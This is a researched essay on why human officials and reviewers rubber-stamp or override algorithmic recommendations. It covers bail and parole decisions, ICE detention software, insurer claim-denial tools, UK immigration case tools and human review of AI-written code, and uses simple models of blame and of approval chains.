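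Judges' selective use of scores wasn't always harsh. Judge Hall admitted using a score to justify releasing a defendant whom the victim wanted in jail. Judge Garcia dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history. A score can therefore help protect a judge from blame for releasing a defendant, but the judge decides when to use it. These are the judges' own accounts, and they may prefer to describe themselves as weighing the evidence, so the interviews can't show how often a score changed a decision.

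### Judges before an election

Massachusetts and New York replaced parole board members around the time blame for their decisions changed, so it is hard to tell whether individual members became more cautious. Elections avoid this problem because the same judge decides cases before and after the vote. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before an election, and their release decisions returned to normal soon after.

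The sample contained 38,953 hearings and 55 judges between November 2016 and July 2019. Seventeen of the judges were up for reelection in 2017, and Angelova and colleagues compared them with the rest. In both groups, the algorithm recommended detention for 20 percent of defendants, and 43 percent of defendants faced a felony charge. Differences between the judges' cases therefore probably don't explain the change, though 17 judges is a small group.

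Judges in this sample usually erred in the opposite direction from parole boards. They released 67 percent of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining and detained 12 percent of those it recommended releasing, or about 13 overrides toward release and 10 toward detention per 100 cases. The judges were more lenient than the tool, so a judge who became more cautious would move closer to its recommendations.

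The threshold model shows how this could happen without any change in the judge's opinion of the algorithm. Suppose a judge has penalties of *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, and the tool recommends detention above a 10 percent risk. The judge's threshold is 0.20, so the judge releases a defendant with a 15 percent risk despite the recommendation. If an election doubles *a*, the threshold falls to 0.11 and the judge detains the same defendant. Anyone who looked only at the agreement rate would think the judge had come to trust the tool.

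If the tool had instead recommended detention only above 25 percent, the judge would have released the defendant in line with its advice in ordinary times. Before the election, the same fear would have led the judge to override it. Accountability for harm therefore predicts which way the final decision moves, but not whether the official will agree with the algorithm, because fear of blame leads to deference only when the algorithm recommends the choice that carries less blame.

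The election result shows that judges respond to blame, but it doesn't show that they saw the recommendation as protection from it. An official might want both to avoid blame and to have that protection, and a decision to detain someone would be particularly easy to defend if the tool had also called that person high risk.

Pretrial misconduct (missing a court date or committing a new crime) changed little during these periods. The additional detainees may mostly have been people who would not have committed misconduct if released, or the effect may have been too small to detect. Angelova and colleagues conclude that public scrutiny from elections will not make judges use algorithms more effectively.

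### Immigration officers who lost the option to release

On June 5, 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed the software its officers used to decide whether to detain people so that it could no longer recommend release. The software could still recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions just before and after the change. Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent.

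Before the change, officers overrode recommendations to release well over half the time but almost never overrode recommendations to detain. Afterwards, the software recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, and officers overrode those recommendations only slightly more often than before. When they did order a release, supervisors became more likely to overrule them. Hausman suggests that officers may have followed detention recommendations so closely because they lack independence, since they answer to supervisors and judges mostly don't.

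Officers resisted the software when it disagreed with their superiors and followed it when it agreed, which supports the idea that accountability determines whether overseers resist or follow an algorithm. This doesn't depend on inferring what officers feared from their decisions, because Hausman describes the change as ICE's own policy decision to increase detention, which is separate evidence of what their superiors wanted.

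Removing a recommendation that officers usually ignored still halved releases, perhaps because some officers were willing to release people only when the software's support gave them cover from blame. But ICE also changed the software's flight-risk scores and cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, and Hausman could not separate the effects of the scores from those of the recommendations. An ICE spokesperson said in Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention* that deportation officers always make the final custody decision, which was formally true both before and after the change.

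Officers can also influence the software. *The human factor*, a study of the same ICE tool, found that contextual factors affected both how officers used it and how the agency edited it. If an agency adjusts its software to match what officers already do, a high agreement rate doesn't show that the software influenced them.

The three groups of officials overrode recommendations in very different ways:

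| Officials | Overrode "release" | Overrode "detain" |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail judges after June 2011 (Albright) | Roughly half the time, by setting money bail | The law made no such recommendation |
| Bail judges, 2016–2019 (Angelova and colleagues) | 12% | 67% |
| ICE officers before June 2017 (Hausman) | Well over half the time | Almost never |

A research summary by the Government of Canada, *Exploring inconsistencies between actuarial measures and final decisions*, cites a recommended standard in which 5 to 15 percent of final assessments differ from the original score, half of them higher and half lower. ICE's overrides were far from evenly split. The bail judges' overrides were closer to an even split, but they occurred in 23 percent of cases, which is above the recommended range.

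The 2016–2019 bail judges don't fit easily with a simple theory of blame, because the public can blame them for crimes too. One difference may be that the law gives them a reason to worry about needless detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a bail system in which judges must release most defendants before trial while minimising misconduct. Unlike New York's parole board, these judges may not hold someone as punishment. The bail judge's *b* is therefore probably larger, but none of these studies measured it.

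### Whether deference makes decisions worse

An official who follows an algorithm to avoid blame may still make better decisions than one who uses independent judgment. In their 2023 study, Angelova and colleagues estimated how well judges' overrides worked by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 80 percent of defendants with an algorithm that released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores.

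About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. Judges in the two groups overrode it about equally often and for defendants with similar scores, so a manager couldn't have told them apart by counting overrides.

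This comparison also limits what blame can explain. A judge who feared headlines but ranked defendants accurately would detain more people, starting with the riskiest. Because the comparison holds the release rate constant, that judge would do as well as the algorithm. The judges who did worse must therefore have misjudged which defendants were dangerous. Blame could have affected how many people they detained, but it doesn't explain those errors.

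The two kinds of error may be connected. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release, the weaker judges detained many more low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct at a given release rate. The effect was concentrated among defendants who resembled those typically arrested for violent crimes. The earlier case seems to have made these judges see danger in the wrong people. The better judges were less likely to react this way, and much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, the experience that some Massachusetts legislators wanted on their parole board after the Cinelli killing.

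Most of these judges would have reduced misconduct by releasing the same number of people but letting the algorithm's ranking decide which ones. Rubber-stamping its recommendations is a different policy, because it would also have changed how many people they released. Either policy would have prevented the best tenth of judges from catching the algorithm's mistakes. Also, no one would have been likely to notice if the algorithm became less accurate, because following it protects officials from blame whether its recommendation is right or wrong.

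### High agreement in Catalonia's prisons

Catalonia has used a risk tool called RisCanvi in its prisons since 2009. Staff such as psychologists and social workers interview prisoners and record information about risk factors, and the tool rates each prisoner as low, medium or high risk. The complete version uses 43 factors. Courts consider the staff's evaluations when deciding on parole, and the tool also informs decisions about temporary leave and transfers between prisons.

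Jordi Camps, a justice department official, said in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that the staff who validate the ratings agree with the algorithm in at least 95 percent of cases. Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi for years, writes that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. The high rate of agreement is surprising if staff fear blame, because they might be expected to protect themselves by raising its ratings often.

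Camps told AlgorithmWatch, however, that a low rating doesn't guarantee a prisoner's release and a high one doesn't prevent it. A validator can accept a low rating and leave the risky decision to someone else, but the New York commissioners who saw the score also had to sign the release. The 95 percent figure therefore shows agreement about risk, and is little evidence of how often decisions depart from what the ratings imply.

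Staff also supply most of the information that produces the rating. An interviewer who thinks a prisoner is dangerous can be stricter when recording remorse or family support, and the software may then return the rating that the interviewer expected. Esthappan cites research describing court officers who adjusted inputs in this way. There is no direct evidence that this happens in Catalonia, but if it does, the agreement rate misses some overrides because staff make them before the algorithm calculates the rating.

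Blame in Catalonia can also fall on staff for failing to use the tool. In March 2024, a prisoner killed a cook at the Mas d'Enric prison. Catalan News reported in *Mas d'Enric prison broke recidivism protocol for inmate who killed staff member* that the man had undergone 14 RisCanvi evaluations since 2016, but staff had not evaluated him again after he punched another prisoner about four months before the killing. Staff who expect this kind of criticism have a reason to complete the assessment and keep its result on file, even if doing so would not help them spot danger.

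How much harm this deference does depends on RisCanvi's accuracy. A 2014 official report gave a sensitivity of 77 percent, meaning that the tool had rated 77 percent of the people who reoffended as medium or high risk. Its specificity was 57 percent, so it had also given those ratings to 43 percent of the people who did not reoffend. According to AlgorithmWatch, an outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82 percent of the tool's predictions of reoffending were wrong. The department has since changed the tool. Singh and Castillo (2026) report in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* that external audits have found a high rate of missed reoffenders and too large a difference in false alarms between Spanish nationals and foreigners.

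Singh and Castillo built new models from 17,542 releases, about 17 times as many as the current version of RisCanvi was trained on. Several models were similarly accurate but sometimes disagreed about the same prisoner, so they propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. If staff kept accepting 95 percent of ratings, this rule would lower many prisoners' recorded risk without any staff member having to take responsibility for a more lenient judgment. It is less certain that more prisoners would leave early, because a judge would still have to grant parole and could still be blamed if a released prisoner committed another crime.

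## How workload, targets and paperwork turn review into approval

An employer can cause rubber-stamping without ordering anyone to obey the software, by allowing too little time for each case, judging staff by how closely their decisions match its output, or demanding written reasons only from people who disagree with it. Doctors at the US health insurer Cigna could refuse to pay a patient's claim without opening the file, whereas prison staff in Catalonia interview a prisoner before anyone accepts a RisCanvi rating.

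### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per denial

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis). Cigna keeps a list of the tests and procedures it accepts for particular illnesses. If a claim pairs a test with a diagnosis that isn't on the list, the software marks it for denial, and one of Cigna's own doctors signs the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022 these doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

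At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours. One medical director alone denied 121,000 claims in two months. Reading each file for five minutes would have taken about 10,000 hours, the full-time work of roughly 30 doctors over the same period, so even a very conscientious doctor could not have reviewed them all.

Cigna chose not to pay for that time. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who developed the system, said reviewing every rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more medical directors. Former executives said an ordinary denial, screened by a nurse and reviewed by a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna used to find it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated it would deny more than 17,800 extra claims a year, saving about $2.4 million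 in medical costs, or about $135 per claim. If an ordinary review costs a few hundred dollars, those denials would save money only if nobody read the files.

A quick denial isn't necessarily wrong. Muney said the list was meant to catch care that Cigna considered unneeded or even harmful, and some mismatches between test and diagnosis may need only a glance. But a list can't account for a patient's individual circumstances. Nick van Terheyden's doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

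Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and said that reviews took place after treatment and so denied nobody care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who had not worked on PxDx, found the explanation implausible because the company had previously been paying these claims. Patients sued in 2023. According to Crooks and Liars (2023), a political blog, they alleged that PxDx was a scheme to deny claims automatically and that it violated a California competition law. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors who were truly rubber-stamping the software's output would struggle to comply with state law.

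Cigna also sends its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they have cleared, so they had a reason to hurry as well as too little time to review each case. But changing the scorecard or halving the queue probably would not have produced real reviews. Former employees said medical directors did not see patient records at all, and two former Cigna doctors said the claims lacked basic information such as the patient's race and gender.

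### UnitedHealth's predicted lengths of stay

People with enough time to read a file may still follow the software if their employer treats every departure from it as a failure. UnitedHealth, another large American insurer, uses a tool called nH Predict to project how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need. Staff apply it to patients with Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run under the US public insurance programme for older people. STAT, a health news outlet, reported that managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping stays within 1 percent of the projected days, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

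If the tool projects a 20-day stay, 1 percent is about five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, one extra day would break it. If it applied to an employee's average, an employee with 100 such patients would have 20 spare days. Suppose the tool underestimated the needs of ten of those patients by five days each. They would need 50 extra days, and the employee could meet the goal only by cutting 30 days from other patients' stays.

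The blame model can include a goal like this as a penalty *k* for departing from the recommendation in either direction. If the software recommends approval, the reviewer approves when *p* < (*b* + *k*)/(*a* + *b*). If it recommends blocking, the reviewer approves only when *p* < (*b* − *k*)/(*a* + *b*). With *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, the threshold without *k* was 0.20. A *k* of 0.5 splits it into 0.30 and 0.10, and between those two risks the reviewer follows the recommendation. At *k* = 1 the reviewer never overrides a recommendation to block, and at *k* = 4 the reviewer never overrides any recommendation. Cover from blame helps a reviewer only after something goes wrong, but an employer can impose *k* on every departure, including correct ones.

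UnitedHealth says it uses the nH Predict tool only as "a guide". Former patients and their heirs sued the company in November 2023, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). When they asked who had developed the tool, UnitedHealth objected that the question rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. A judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrode them, but let the contract claims proceed because UnitedHealth's plan documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using nH Predict in 2019. That timing doesn't prove that staff deferred to the tool, because a company could tighten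 its criteria in the same year it adopted new software.

The lawsuit may produce better evidence. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents dating back to November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care. The company had wanted to hand over evaluation documents only for medical directors. These records could show whether the 1 percent goal existed in the form STAT described and whether employees were penalized for missing it.

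The court has not yet decided whether nH Predict made the coverage decisions. In August 2026 the patients were still opposing UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence more than a year after the deadline, according to their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). They have until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

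### UK caseworkers who must explain a rejection

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which applies rules to migrants' records and recommends which action a caseworker should consider next. The caseworker accepts or rejects the recommendation. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained documents about IPIC through freedom of information requests. According to its *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International argues that officials with targets and backlogs will rubber-stamp the recommendations because it is less work.

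The Home Office told the regulator that it encouraged staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and set no targets for accepting or rejecting them, according to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) on Privacy International's request. It also said that accepting a recommendation doesn't trigger any action, because staff still have to enter the action in the main casework system. The ICO accepted this account, but it was ruling on whether the Home Office could keep parts of the documents secret and did not examine how caseworkers behave.

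Both accounts could be true. An office with no target for acceptances can still have a target for completed cases, which makes the quicker answer attractive. Accepting may not be quicker, though, because a caseworker who accepts must make an entry in a second system, while one who rejects must write an explanation. Timing both tasks would show which decision the paperwork encourages. Asking for reasons also has a legitimate use, since they can reveal a faulty rule or a wrong record.

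Kentucky's judges, US federal supervision officers and New York's parole board still overrode recommendations when they had to give written reasons, but these officials had more to fear from blame than from paperwork. The parole commissioner in the earlier example expected blame of 0.4 for releasing a prisoner with a 10 percent risk and 0.045 for refusing him. The burden of writing a reason for the refusal would have to exceed 0.355 to change the decision. If a caseworker expects no consequences for accepting a bad recommendation, even a few minutes of typing could deter an override. Requiring written reasons only for overrides should therefore matter most where reviewers have little to lose by agreeing.

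Privacy International took its objections to the ICO on August 18, 2025. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* asks the regulator to examine how the Home Office processes migrants' data through IPIC and a second tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool.

### Why wrong refusals stay hidden

In one internal document, Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. The list focuses on tests that cost a few hundred dollars, and former employees said that many patients pay the bill to avoid the hassle. If 30,000 of the 300,000 denials were wrong and those patients appealed at the expected rate, appeals would reveal only 1,500 of the mistakes. People with a good case may appeal more often, but even van Terheyden, a doctor himself, had to go through two reviews.

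Prendergast's model has the opposite result because, in it, clients who are wrongly refused always complain. In the earlier example, refusing was slightly more likely than granting to bring a penalty, so the official granted a claim that was probably undeserved. If only one wronged client in 20 complained, the chance of a penalty for refusing would fall from 10 percent to 0.5 percent, while the chance for granting would stay at 9 percent, so the official would refuse. With the same rates of investigation and audit, this official would grant a claim only when more than two-thirds sure that it was valid. Whether a system that relies on complaints to catch errors protects clients therefore depends on how hard it is to complain.

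When a patient loses rehabilitation, the family can show that the patient went home after 20 days and got worse, but not how well the patient would have recovered with another two weeks. Similarly, nobody can observe how a prisoner who was refused release would have behaved if freed.

Migrants may not know they have anything to complain about. Privacy International says that the Home Office doesn't tell them that IPIC exists or how it uses their data, and that immigration records have listed thousands of people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. The Home Office keeps some of the criteria secret because it thinks people would use them to evade enforcement, and the ICO allowed this. A migrant who successfully challenges a later decision may never learn that a caseworker had accepted a recommendation based on a faulty record, and the caseworker may never learn of the mistake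 either.

### A company that told its engineers to double their output

Software companies can measure the effects of excessive approvals more easily than insurers can measure the effects of excessive refusals, because approved code goes into use. Programmers submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague usually reviews before it is merged into the shared code. If a merged change causes trouble, someone can revert it.

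In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 who had been active for at least three months, output per active developer reached 2.09 times its early 2025 level.

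| | Before the increase | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |
| Had any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Had a human-written review comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a human without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Had an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, and silent approvals roughly doubled. Based on the figures in the table, about 8 of each developer's 21 monthly pull requests drew a human comment at the start and about 9 of 44 did at the end, so nearly all the additional pull requests went through without one.

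The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, which may mean that review remained sound. If reviewers had begun letting bad code through, reverts and repairs should both have become more common. He and colleagues found that developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the 7 or 14 days after merging AI-written code. After allowing for size, AI-written pull requests were also as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer from first human review to merging. Some silent approvals must also have come from reviewers who read the code carefully and found nothing wrong.

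But reverts would also stay stable if reviewers stopped reading and the code happened to be good. Somebody has to notice a problem before reverting a change, and a security hole or code that makes later work harder can go unnoticed for months. He and colleagues warn that the measure misses defects, incidents and maintainability. They also found that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but they had no records to show whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because it would be very high if reviewers approved everything.

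The figures show only that human attention did not grow with the amount of code and that the company saw no sudden drop in quality over the period. AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or the earlier human comments may seldom have prevented a revert. An experiment with planted bugs could distinguish these explanations, as could comparing later defects in commented and silently approved code of the same kind.

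Some of the decline in human review came from a company decision, not rubber-stamping. Late in the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, without a human reviewer. Any rubber-stamping would be among the pull requests that people approved without comment.

It is less clear that the target caused the decline in written review. Output rose only about 10 percent at the date of the mandate, and most of the gain came as developers adopted AI tools and kept using them. The workload may have left reviewers with too much to read, or they may have hurried because their colleagues' merged pull requests were being counted. Approval fatigue would look the same. The company measured its target, the number of merged pull requests, which reflected the extra speed but not the loss of written review.

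Two studies suggest that review can become thin even where no executive has set a target. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code had these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, the reverse of the pattern for code written by people alone. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covered 224 organisations and found that the human review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written pull requests than for others. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so it may reflect who was using AI more than how reviewers treated the code.

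### Pennsylvania judges who ignored the tool

Early in the pandemic, Pennsylvania told its criminal courts to start consulting the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which uses facts such as age and previous convictions to estimate the risk of a new conviction within three years of release. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 23 judges and other legal officials and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it. They called it "useless", "boring" and "a waste of time", and some didn't know that their courts were supposed to be using it. The state sentencing commission's early analysis found no effect on sentences.

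Pruss mentions no target for following Pennsylvania's sentencing tool and no penalty for ignoring it, though the study doesn't establish that nobody monitored its use. If judges answered to no one for ignoring the tool, they lost nothing by doing so, whereas an insurer's medical director who ignored PxDx would have fallen behind. The judges' behaviour would then fit the claim that people defer to software when deferring serves them.

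A simpler explanation is that the tool was not very useful. After years of pressure from activists, lawyers and academics, the commission had stopped showing judges the risk scores. The final version only encouraged them to order more information, usually a presentence report, for low- and high-risk defendants. In many counties the report contained facts a judge could learn by talking to the defendant, and in some others it already included a different risk assessment. The report could take 60 days to prepare, while the defendant might be waiting in jail. One judge refused to hold defendants for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so".

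Following this recommendation therefore took more work than ignoring it, the reverse of the situation at Cigna. Judges and medical directors may both have taken the easier course. General distrust of software doesn't explain the judges' behaviour well, since most wanted more data when sentencing, and even self-described "cheerleaders" for risk tools dismissed this one. Some objected that a formula could be racially biased or take away their discretion, and one said, "I was elected to be a judge, not a robot," but Pruss found that such concerns were secondary.

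### Remedies

The simplest remedy for one-sided paperwork is to require the same written reason whichever answer the reviewer gives. This removes *k* from the model, so the paperwork no longer favours agreement, but it doesn't make anyone read the file. Kentucky's judges could meet a similar requirement with the words "flight risk", and Le and Kunz's complacent participants were more inclined to trust wrong AI output when they were held accountable for following a process. Equal paperwork also takes a lot of time at high volume. One minute of writing for each of Cigna's 300,000 denials would have taken 5,000 hours instead of 100.

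An office could reduce this extra work by asking for reasons on a random tenth of decisions, both acceptances and rejections, chosen only after the reviewer has decided. Reviewers would then have to be ready to defend any decision but would rarely have to write anything. The Home Office could test its rule that reviewers must explain rejections by dropping it in half of its teams. If rejections rose, checking the extra ones would show whether the rule had been discouraging good rejections or careless ones.

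Targets are harder to fix because the obvious correction can do harm. If UnitedHealth replaced its goal of matching the prediction with a minimum number of departures from the prediction, staff could meet the new goal by changing the wrong cases. In Almog's field experiment, workers who knew an evaluator could see their use of AI relied on it less and performed worse. The Home Office's stated policy of having no targets for acceptances or rejections avoids both mistakes, provided its other targets don't reward the faster answer. He et al. recommend setting targets for how much code people review, and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output. They also recommend deciding in advance which changes don't need human review. Doing so at least makes clear which approvals a person is supposed to be responsible for.

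An insurer could have outside doctors check a random sample of denials for wrong refusals instead of waiting for appeals. For a medical director who denies 60,000 claims a month, a 1 percent sample would be 600 files, which would take 100 hours to check at ten minutes each. The sample would find fewer individual mistakes than a large number of appeals, but it would give an error rate for each medical director that didn't depend on which patients were persistent enough to complain. In the model, this would raise *b*, the penalty for a needless block, without changing *a*.

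Giving reviewers more time may not be enough if they are already used to agreeing. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes research in which people who received direct answers from an AI system relied on it more over time and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. Spatola recommends testing whether officials can still detect failures after long exposure to a system, and checking that they have realistic time for scrutiny. Both proposals are sensible, but Spatola does not measure their effects. There is also little direct evidence on requiring the same paperwork for accepting a recommendation as for rejecting it. Experiments on effort and rewards suggest that people check more when checking is easier or when they lose something by making mistakes, but they don't show how much an insurer's or an immigration office's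 error rate would fall.

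## What a reviewer who can only say no can and cannot correct

A reviewer who can only veto proposals can stop a harmful one, or stop a harmless one by mistake, but cannot supply a good action that the system never proposed. Many of the system's mistakes can therefore remain even when the reviewer has plenty of time and no fear of blame.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are harmful. A cautious reviewer who blocks 95 percent of the harmful proposals and 30 percent of the harmless ones lets 1 harmful proposal through and blocks 294 harmless ones. A lax reviewer who blocks 10 percent of the harmful proposals and 0.5 percent of the harmless ones lets 18 harmful proposals through and blocks about 5 harmless ones. Of the 993 proposals the lax reviewer approves, 1.8 percent are harmful, compared with 2 percent without review.

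The cautious reviewer prevents 17 more harms than the lax one but makes 289 more needless blocks, so the cautious reviewer is better only if one harm is worse than 17 needless blocks. If a harm is only four times as bad as a needless block, as in the earlier parole example, the total loss, measured in needless blocks, is 80 with no reviewer, 77 with the lax one and 298 with the cautious one. If a harm is 100 times as bad, the totals are 2,000, 1,805 and 394.

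Suppose the system also failed to propose 50 actions that would have done good. Neither reviewer can add them. Even a perfect reviewer, who blocks all 20 harmful proposals and nothing else, can approve only 980 of the 1,030 good actions. Blocking can help indirectly if the system, or the person running it, learns from the refusal and proposes something better. That is more likely when the reviewer gives reasons, because a refusal alone doesn't show what was wrong.

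### Adding a second reviewer

Organisations often respond to a mistake by requiring another approval. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied how an organisation's structure combines the errors of people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. They compared two extremes. In a hierarchy, as under Victoria's two-panel rule for parole, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a polyarchy, it goes ahead if any one reviewer approves it, as when an author takes a rejected manuscript to another publisher.

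If two reviewers each approve a proposal with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, a hierarchy approves it with probability *p*² and a polyarchy with probability 2*p* − *p*². The hierarchy approves less often than a single reviewer and the polyarchy more often, whether or not the proposal is harmful. Two cautious reviewers in series, like Victoria's two panels in the earlier example, pass only 49 percent of harmless proposals.

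| Who must approve | Harmful proposals let through, of 20 | Harmless proposals blocked, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| One lax reviewer | 18 | 5 |
| Two lax reviewers, both | 16 | 10 |
| One cautious reviewer | 1 | 294 |
| Two cautious reviewers, both | 0.05 | 500 |
| Two cautious reviewers, either | 2 | 88 |
| Three cautious reviewers, any two | 0.15 | 212 |

The first cautious reviewer prevents 19 harms and blocks about 15 harmless proposals for each harm prevented. Requiring a second reviewer's approval as well prevents about one more harm and blocks another 206 harmless proposals. If the second reviewer can instead approve proposals the first has blocked, 206 more harmless proposals go through, along with about one more harmful one. Allowing appeals against the cautious reviewer's refusals is therefore worth more than requiring a second approval, unless one harm is worse than about 217 needless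 blocks.

Only the majority vote among three reviewers does better than one cautious reviewer in both columns, because the other two can outvote a reviewer who makes either kind of mistake. It also takes up to three times as much work. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) examines this trade-off and works out how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require.

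These figures assume that the reviewers' errors are independent, which is unlikely if both read the same file and find the same things alarming. If each reviewer approves a proposal with probability *p* and their decisions have correlation *r*, both approve it with probability *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). With a correlation of 0.5, two cautious reviewers pass 59.5 percent of harmless proposals and let through an average of about 0.5 harmful ones. With a correlation of 1, adding the second reviewer has no effect.

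Two reviewers can do worse than one if each relies on the other. Of the 687 proposals a cautious reviewer approves, only one is harmful. In the earlier model, looking closely is worthwhile if *qda* exceeds the effort of 0.01. For the second reviewer, *q*, the chance that a proposal is harmful, is now 1/687, so even with a chance of detection of 0.8 and a penalty of 4, the gain is only about 0.005, and the second reviewer signs without reading. That does little damage while the first reviewer stays careful. But if the first reviewer also becomes lax, expecting the second to catch mistakes, 16 harmful proposals get through, compared with one with a single careful reviewer.

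An approval chain can also reduce the number of good proposals people make. Sah and Stiglitz note in their 1984 working paper, also called *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, that an organisation's structure affects which projects are available to it. Suppose a proposal takes 60 minutes to prepare and saves 90 minutes if approved. With one cautious reviewer, the expected saving is 63 minutes, so the proposal is just worth preparing. With two in series, it is 44 minutes, so a sensible employee wouldn't prepare the proposal, and a count of blocked proposals would miss the loss.

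California's parole hearings show how people can avoid a reviewer who might refuse them. Commissioners who refuse parole must set the next hearing 3, 5, 7, 10 or 15 years ahead. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Promoting Equity in the Parole Hearing Process* (2023), prisoners postponed 1,758 of the 8,722 hearings scheduled for 2021, and in another 301 cases conceded that they were unsuitable for release. The office, which advises the state legislature, thinks some may do this to avoid a longer wait after a refusal. Some of those prisoners would presumably have been refused anyway, but the commissioners had no chance to release any who would have won.

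### The UK justice secretary's referral power

In England and Wales, the justice secretary must release a prisoner when the Parole Board directs it. Since December 31, 2025, the minister has been able to make the board refer some of these decisions to the High Court. Under the government's *Parole referral power guidance* (2025), this power applies only to cases of murder, rape, terrorism, and causing or allowing the death of a child. The minister must believe that the release would undermine public confidence in the parole system, and that the court might not be satisfied that the prisoner no longer needs to be confined to protect the public.

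Only the minister can use the power, and only against a release. A minister told Parliament in November 2025 that about one in four of the board's reviews ended in a decision to release, according to Parallel Parliament's *Reconsideration Mechanism and the Parole Board Rules 2019 Debate* (2025). The minister could therefore use the power in at most about 250 of every 1,000 reviews, and could not use it to correct a needless refusal among the other 750. New York's courts have the reverse power and can use it only against refusals.

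The court can do slightly more than veto a release. If it lets the release go ahead, it can also give directions about the conditions of the prisoner's licence. Otherwise it must quash the release. Meanwhile the prisoner stays in prison.

The ministry's policy, *Applicability of the Secretary of State Referral Power*, reserves referral for "rare and exceptional circumstances". Media coverage and victims' opposition do not justify a referral without wider evidence that the prisoner may not meet the release test. Even so, barristers in No5's *The Parole Board new powers and new challenges* (2025) called the power a significant attack on the board's independence.

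The first referral concerned a man serving 20 years for raping his daughter and stepdaughter, whom the court calls XDW. The board directed his release on February 10, 2026, and the minister had the case referred on March 31. A court officer then misspelt an email address, and government lawyers didn't formally serve the claim until April 30, well past the deadline. In *Secretary of State for Justice v XDW*, the judge, Pepperall (2026), allowed the extra time. In mid-June, four months after the board's decision, the case was still waiting for its final hearing, and the court cannot undo that delay even if it agrees with the board.

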